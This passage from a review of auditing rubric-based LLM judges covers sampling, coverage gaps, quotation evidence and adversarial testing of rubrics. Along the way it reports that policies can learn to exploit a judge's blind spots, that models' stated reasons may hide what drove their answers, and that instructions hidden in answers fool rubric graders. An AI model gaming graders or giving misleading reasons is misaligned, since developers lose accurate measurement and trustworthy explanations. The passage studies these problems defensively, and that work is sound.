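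A low overall error rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose the penicillin criterion accounts for 1% of verdicts and the judge gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 300 verdicts would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. An auditor who cares most about a few critical criteria should therefore sample each of those separately.

Passes and fails also need separate samples. If 30% of verdicts are passes, a sample of 300 verdicts contains only about 90 passes. Finding no mistakes among those 90 shows that fewer than about 3.3% of passes are wrong, a bound that may be too loose when the main worry is undeserved credit.

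An audit's result applies only to the set of answers the auditor sampled from. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a growing share of the new credit a weak judge gives can be undeserved as training goes on, so an audit from early in training may understate how much undeserved credit later answers receive.

### What a clean sample leaves out

No sample of verdicts can reveal a fault that the criteria don't cover. In the cloud-security experiment, the 12 reports with unforeseen omissions each received six verdicts under the hand-written rubric, or 72 in all. An auditor could check all 72 and find no mistake, yet all 12 reports passed when they should have failed. The auditor would be falsely reassured, and the high agreement between the three judges would add to that reassurance.

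Nagl describes another case, from the exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. A model judge, given the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three model-written judgments 85–90 out of 100. The committee had given them 8–37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Separate verdicts on each criterion could help an auditor find the cause of such a difference. If a criterion covered the error, the auditor would find a wrong verdict. If all the verdicts were right, the fault would lie in the list of criteria or in how the points added up.

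To audit coverage, someone has to read whole outputs without the rubric and look for anything wrong with them. Suppose a fault affects a share $f$ of outputs, and a reviewer who reads an affected output recognizes the fault with probability $q$. The chance of finding it at least once in $n$ outputs is

$$1-(1-fq)^n$$

A reviewer who always recognizes a fault that affects 5% of outputs must read about 60 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the reviewer recognizes it only half the time, the number rises to about 120. For a reviewer who doesn't know about the danger of carbimazole, $q$, the probability of recognizing the fault, is 0, so they won't notice the missing warning however many outputs they read.

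This kind of review is better for finding missing criteria than for setting grades. Nagl notes that experts can recognize a sound solution that is missing from the answer key, but they disagree widely when they grade freely. In one study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German mock law exams, using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

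### Requiring quotations as evidence

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) introduce RULERS, a method that makes a judge's verdicts easier to check.

1. A language model turns a human-written rubric into a checklist and sets rules for the evidence each item needs.
2. A program saves the checklist with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The judge uses this same version for every answer.
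3. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supports its marks with quotations. A program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the sentence the judge cites.
4. A statistical model, fitted to 200 human-scored examples, converts the marks into a score on the human scale.

Keeping one fixed version matters because small edits to a rubric can shift verdicts without anyone noticing.

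Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When GPT-4o-mini graded student essays, agreement rose from 0.46 with ordinary scoring to 0.71 with RULERS. Adjusting the ordinary scores to the same human examples raised agreement to 0.54, so the adjustment explains only part of the gain. Removing the quotations from RULERS lowered agreement to 0.68, which could easily be chance. The quotations may therefore help mainly by letting people check the verdicts, rather than by making the verdicts more accurate.

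The texts came mostly from students, language learners and older models, so the judges were probably more capable than most of the writers. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that the locked rubric will keep any gaps in the original.

Nagl separates three questions about a quotation: whether it is in the answer, whether it means in context what the judge claims, and whether it deserves the points. A program can settle only the first. For example, a judge might credit the sore-throat reply with recommending a throat swab and quote "doctors sometimes take a swab", which is in the reply but doesn't recommend one.

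Quotations also don't work for every criterion. If the verdict is that a reply omits something, there is no passage to quote. For criteria that no short quotation can settle, such as some matters of taste, RULERS can lower its confidence or refer the case for human review.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A judge can give a sensible reason that had little to do with its verdict. Hong and colleagues cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which found that models' explanations could leave out a feature of the prompt that had changed their answers. The models it tested are now old and weren't acting as rubric judges, so the result may not carry over to current judges.

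More recently, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found that the text of a criterion alone can predict the verdict. This is indirect evidence that a judge may be deciding first and then finding a sentence that seems to support the decision. But some criteria are easier to meet than others, so a predictable verdict isn't necessarily careless.

An auditor can test a judge's stated reason by changing the answer. If the judge cites one sentence as its reason for passing an answer on the penicillin criterion, the auditor can delete that sentence and have the judge grade the answer again. If the answer still passes and nothing else in it makes the same point, the sentence wasn't the real basis for the verdict.

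When a developer is only measuring a finished model, a correct verdict may be enough even if the reason is wrong. The reason matters more in training, because a policy can learn to exploit a judge that gives credit whenever the word "swab" appears. Explanations can still help people sort errors, as they did when Mahmoud and colleagues identified their three failure types, but they don't establish what caused the errors.

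### Testing with known outcomes

Nagl proposes testing the judge and rubric together on answers whose correct outcomes the tester already knows. An empty answer, an off-topic answer and a copy of the question should score near zero, while a reference solution should score high. The tester also edits a real answer and decides in advance how much the score may change. Padding and invented legal authorities must not raise the score, a paraphrase must not change it, and removing a decisive reason must lower it. A sound alternative solution must not lose credit.

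The review proposes these tests but doesn't report running them, and Nagl says they can show only that known attacks fail. In one study Nagl cites, attacks that hid instructions in answers succeeded against rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts on average.

These tests can find problems even when every verdict is correct. For example, the blank sore-throat reply that scores 0.20 under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula would fail Nagl's test for empty answers because of how the formula turns verdicts into a score. If a tester adds the carbimazole warning and the score doesn't rise, the rubric is missing a criterion.

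### Auditing the rubric itself

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) audit rubrics that apply to many questions. They check whether the criteria are well written, whether judges using them agree, whether the rubric helps a judge predict which answers people prefer, and whether bad answers can get high scores.

Three models carry out the check for bad answers. Kimi K2 Thinking reads a criterion and writes an answer that should score well while violating the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scores the answer from 0 to 10. Mistral Large 3 then decides whether the answer violates the purpose, without seeing the score. An attack succeeds if the score is at least 7 and Mistral finds a violation. Kimi, a reasoning model, was probably the strongest of the three.

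The table compares rubrics from several methods. Agreement between judges is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges | Successful attacks | Judge chose the answer people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
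| PReMISE, repaired against attacks | 0.52 | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% | 68.7% |

Roy and colleagues compared six methods on four checks, and none did best on all four. Judges agreed with each other about equally often when using the AgentEval and Inverse CAI rubrics, but attacks were much more successful against Inverse CAI. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the fewest successful attacks. So an auditor can't assume that a rubric is hard to exploit just because judges agree when they apply it.

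They repaired their own rubrics by rewriting criteria, for example to cap the score of an answer with a particular fault. This reduced successful attacks by about 10 percentage points and barely changed agreement. The exact rates are uncertain because people confirmed only 72.7% of the violations the checking model reported, and because a stronger attacker might find more weaknesses.

Each attack targets the purpose of a listed criterion, so the audit can miss a quality that no criterion covers. RubricArmor comes closer to auditing the rubric's coverage because its attacker looks for any serious defect.

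### Dividing credit among criteria

When an answer must meet every criterion to pass, an auditor may want to know which criteria are useful and which cause mistakes. Asgari and colleagues assess this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. Counting how often each criterion fails an answer can mislead, because several criteria may fail the same answer.

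Take one failed answer, and let $F$ be the set of criteria that the judge says it doesn't meet. Now imagine building the rubric by adding its criteria in random order, with the judge's verdicts fixed. The answer passes until the first criterion from $F$ arrives and changes the result to a fail. Later criteria make no further difference, and criteria outside $F$ never change the result. Every criterion in $F$ is equally likely to arrive first, so the average contribution of criterion $j$ is

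$$\phi_j=\begin{cases}1/|F| & \text{if } j \text{ is in } F\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of criteria in $F$. The shares for each failed answer add up to 1. A criterion earns credit for its share in failing bad answers and blame for its share in failing correct ones. Asgari and colleagues illustrate this with four criteria and five answers.

| Answer | Right result | A | B | C | D |
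|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Fail | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Fail | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total credit** | | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Total blame** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The credits add up to three, the number of bad answers caught, and the blame adds up to one, the number of correct answers wrongly failed. Criterion A should stay because it is the only one that catches answer 1. Removing B or C alone changes no result. Removing D corrects the mistake on answer 4, and B and C still catch answer 3. But removing B, C and D together would let answer 3 pass, so an auditor has to recalculate the credit after each change.

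The method needs only the judge's stored verdicts and one pass-or-fail label for each answer. Asgari and colleagues used it to trace why their hand-written rubric failed 34 of 36 correct reports after Opus revised it. The method assigned 19.3 of the 34 units of blame to criteria Opus had added and the other 14.7 to criteria it had rewritten.

### Rules for accepting revisions

Since model reviewers often remove useful criteria, Asgari and colleagues tested rules for deciding which revisions to accept.

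| Rule | What it blocks | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Test the revision on labelled reports | A whole revision that does clearly worse on reports from four environments | It accepted a revision that changed no results there but cut the share of correct reports passed elsewhere from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Protect criteria by origin | Changes to criteria that came from people or labelled examples, and new criteria that fail more than half the reports | It accepted harmful new criteria that failed fewer reports |
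| Use credit and blame | Deleting the only criterion that catches a bad report, adding one that fails a correct report, or a rewrite that does either | It let reviewers delete the open coverage criterion |

The credit rule failed because the fault was rare. Each environment had only one report with an unforeseen omission, and to keep the test fair, the researchers ignored a report's own label when choosing which criteria to use on it. Without that label, they had no evidence that the open coverage criterion caught anything the others missed, so the rule let them delete that criterion. The share of unforeseen omissions caught then fell from 100% to 25–50%.

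A criterion that earns no credit may be useless, or it may guard against a fault that none of the labelled answers contains. For example, a criterion about carbimazole would earn no credit unless a labelled answer to a patient taking the drug left out the warning. Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two labelled examples of each rare fault in every environment, but people can provide these only for faults they already know about.

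Combining the credit rule with protection by origin worked best, keeping 9 of 10 series of revisions within 5 percentage points of their starting quality. In the other series, Sonnet had rewritten the coverage criterion so heavily that the program treated it as new. The revised criterion then failed some correct reports, and the share that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

These rules mainly preserve what a rubric can already do. When the researchers applied the combined rule to one series of Opus's revisions, the hand-written rubric kept nearly all its accuracy on correct reports but still caught none of the unforeseen omissions.

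### When the auditor lacks expertise

A person with no medical training can check whether a reply gives the dose that a criterion requires, but not whether that dose is right. Auditing verdicts can therefore take much less expertise than auditing the criteria. But for a criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care", the auditor needs medical knowledge to check even the verdict.

Experts also disagree about verdicts. In a study that Nagl cites, attorneys applied yes-or-no criteria to models' answers to legal research questions. Agreement among the attorneys was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Model judges reached 0.71–0.73, but the study compared them with the attorneys' majority decision, which is less erratic than any one attorney's. So a model judge isn't necessarily wrong when a single expert disagrees with it.

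The sampling result is less reassuring if auditors miss mistakes. If they notice only half of a judge's errors, finding none in 300 verdicts puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 2%, rather than 1%. They may miss more if they see the judge's verdict first, since human graders tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. Nagl therefore advises examiners to form their own view before looking at a model's grade. No one has tested whether examiners who do this would correct a confident mistake by the model.

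*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. People label a sample of an application's answers, and the tool uses only the model judges that agree well enough with those labels. To save time, it shows reviewers a judge's suggested label, which could influence their own. Reviewers have to choose a label themselves instead of just approving the suggestion. This may reduce the suggestion's influence, though the pilot study didn't measure it.

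The tool accepts a judge whose macro-F1 is above 0.5. With two equally common labels, random guessing scores about 0.5, so this threshold is low. In the three-week pilot, people reviewed about 40 outputs across four applications. Even if they had checked one verdict on each and found no errors, they could conclude only that the error rate was below about 7%.

Tan and colleagues say that passing the threshold does not guarantee correctness or coverage. They also warn that teams who evaluate an application after every small change may stop labelling samples and rely only on the model judges.
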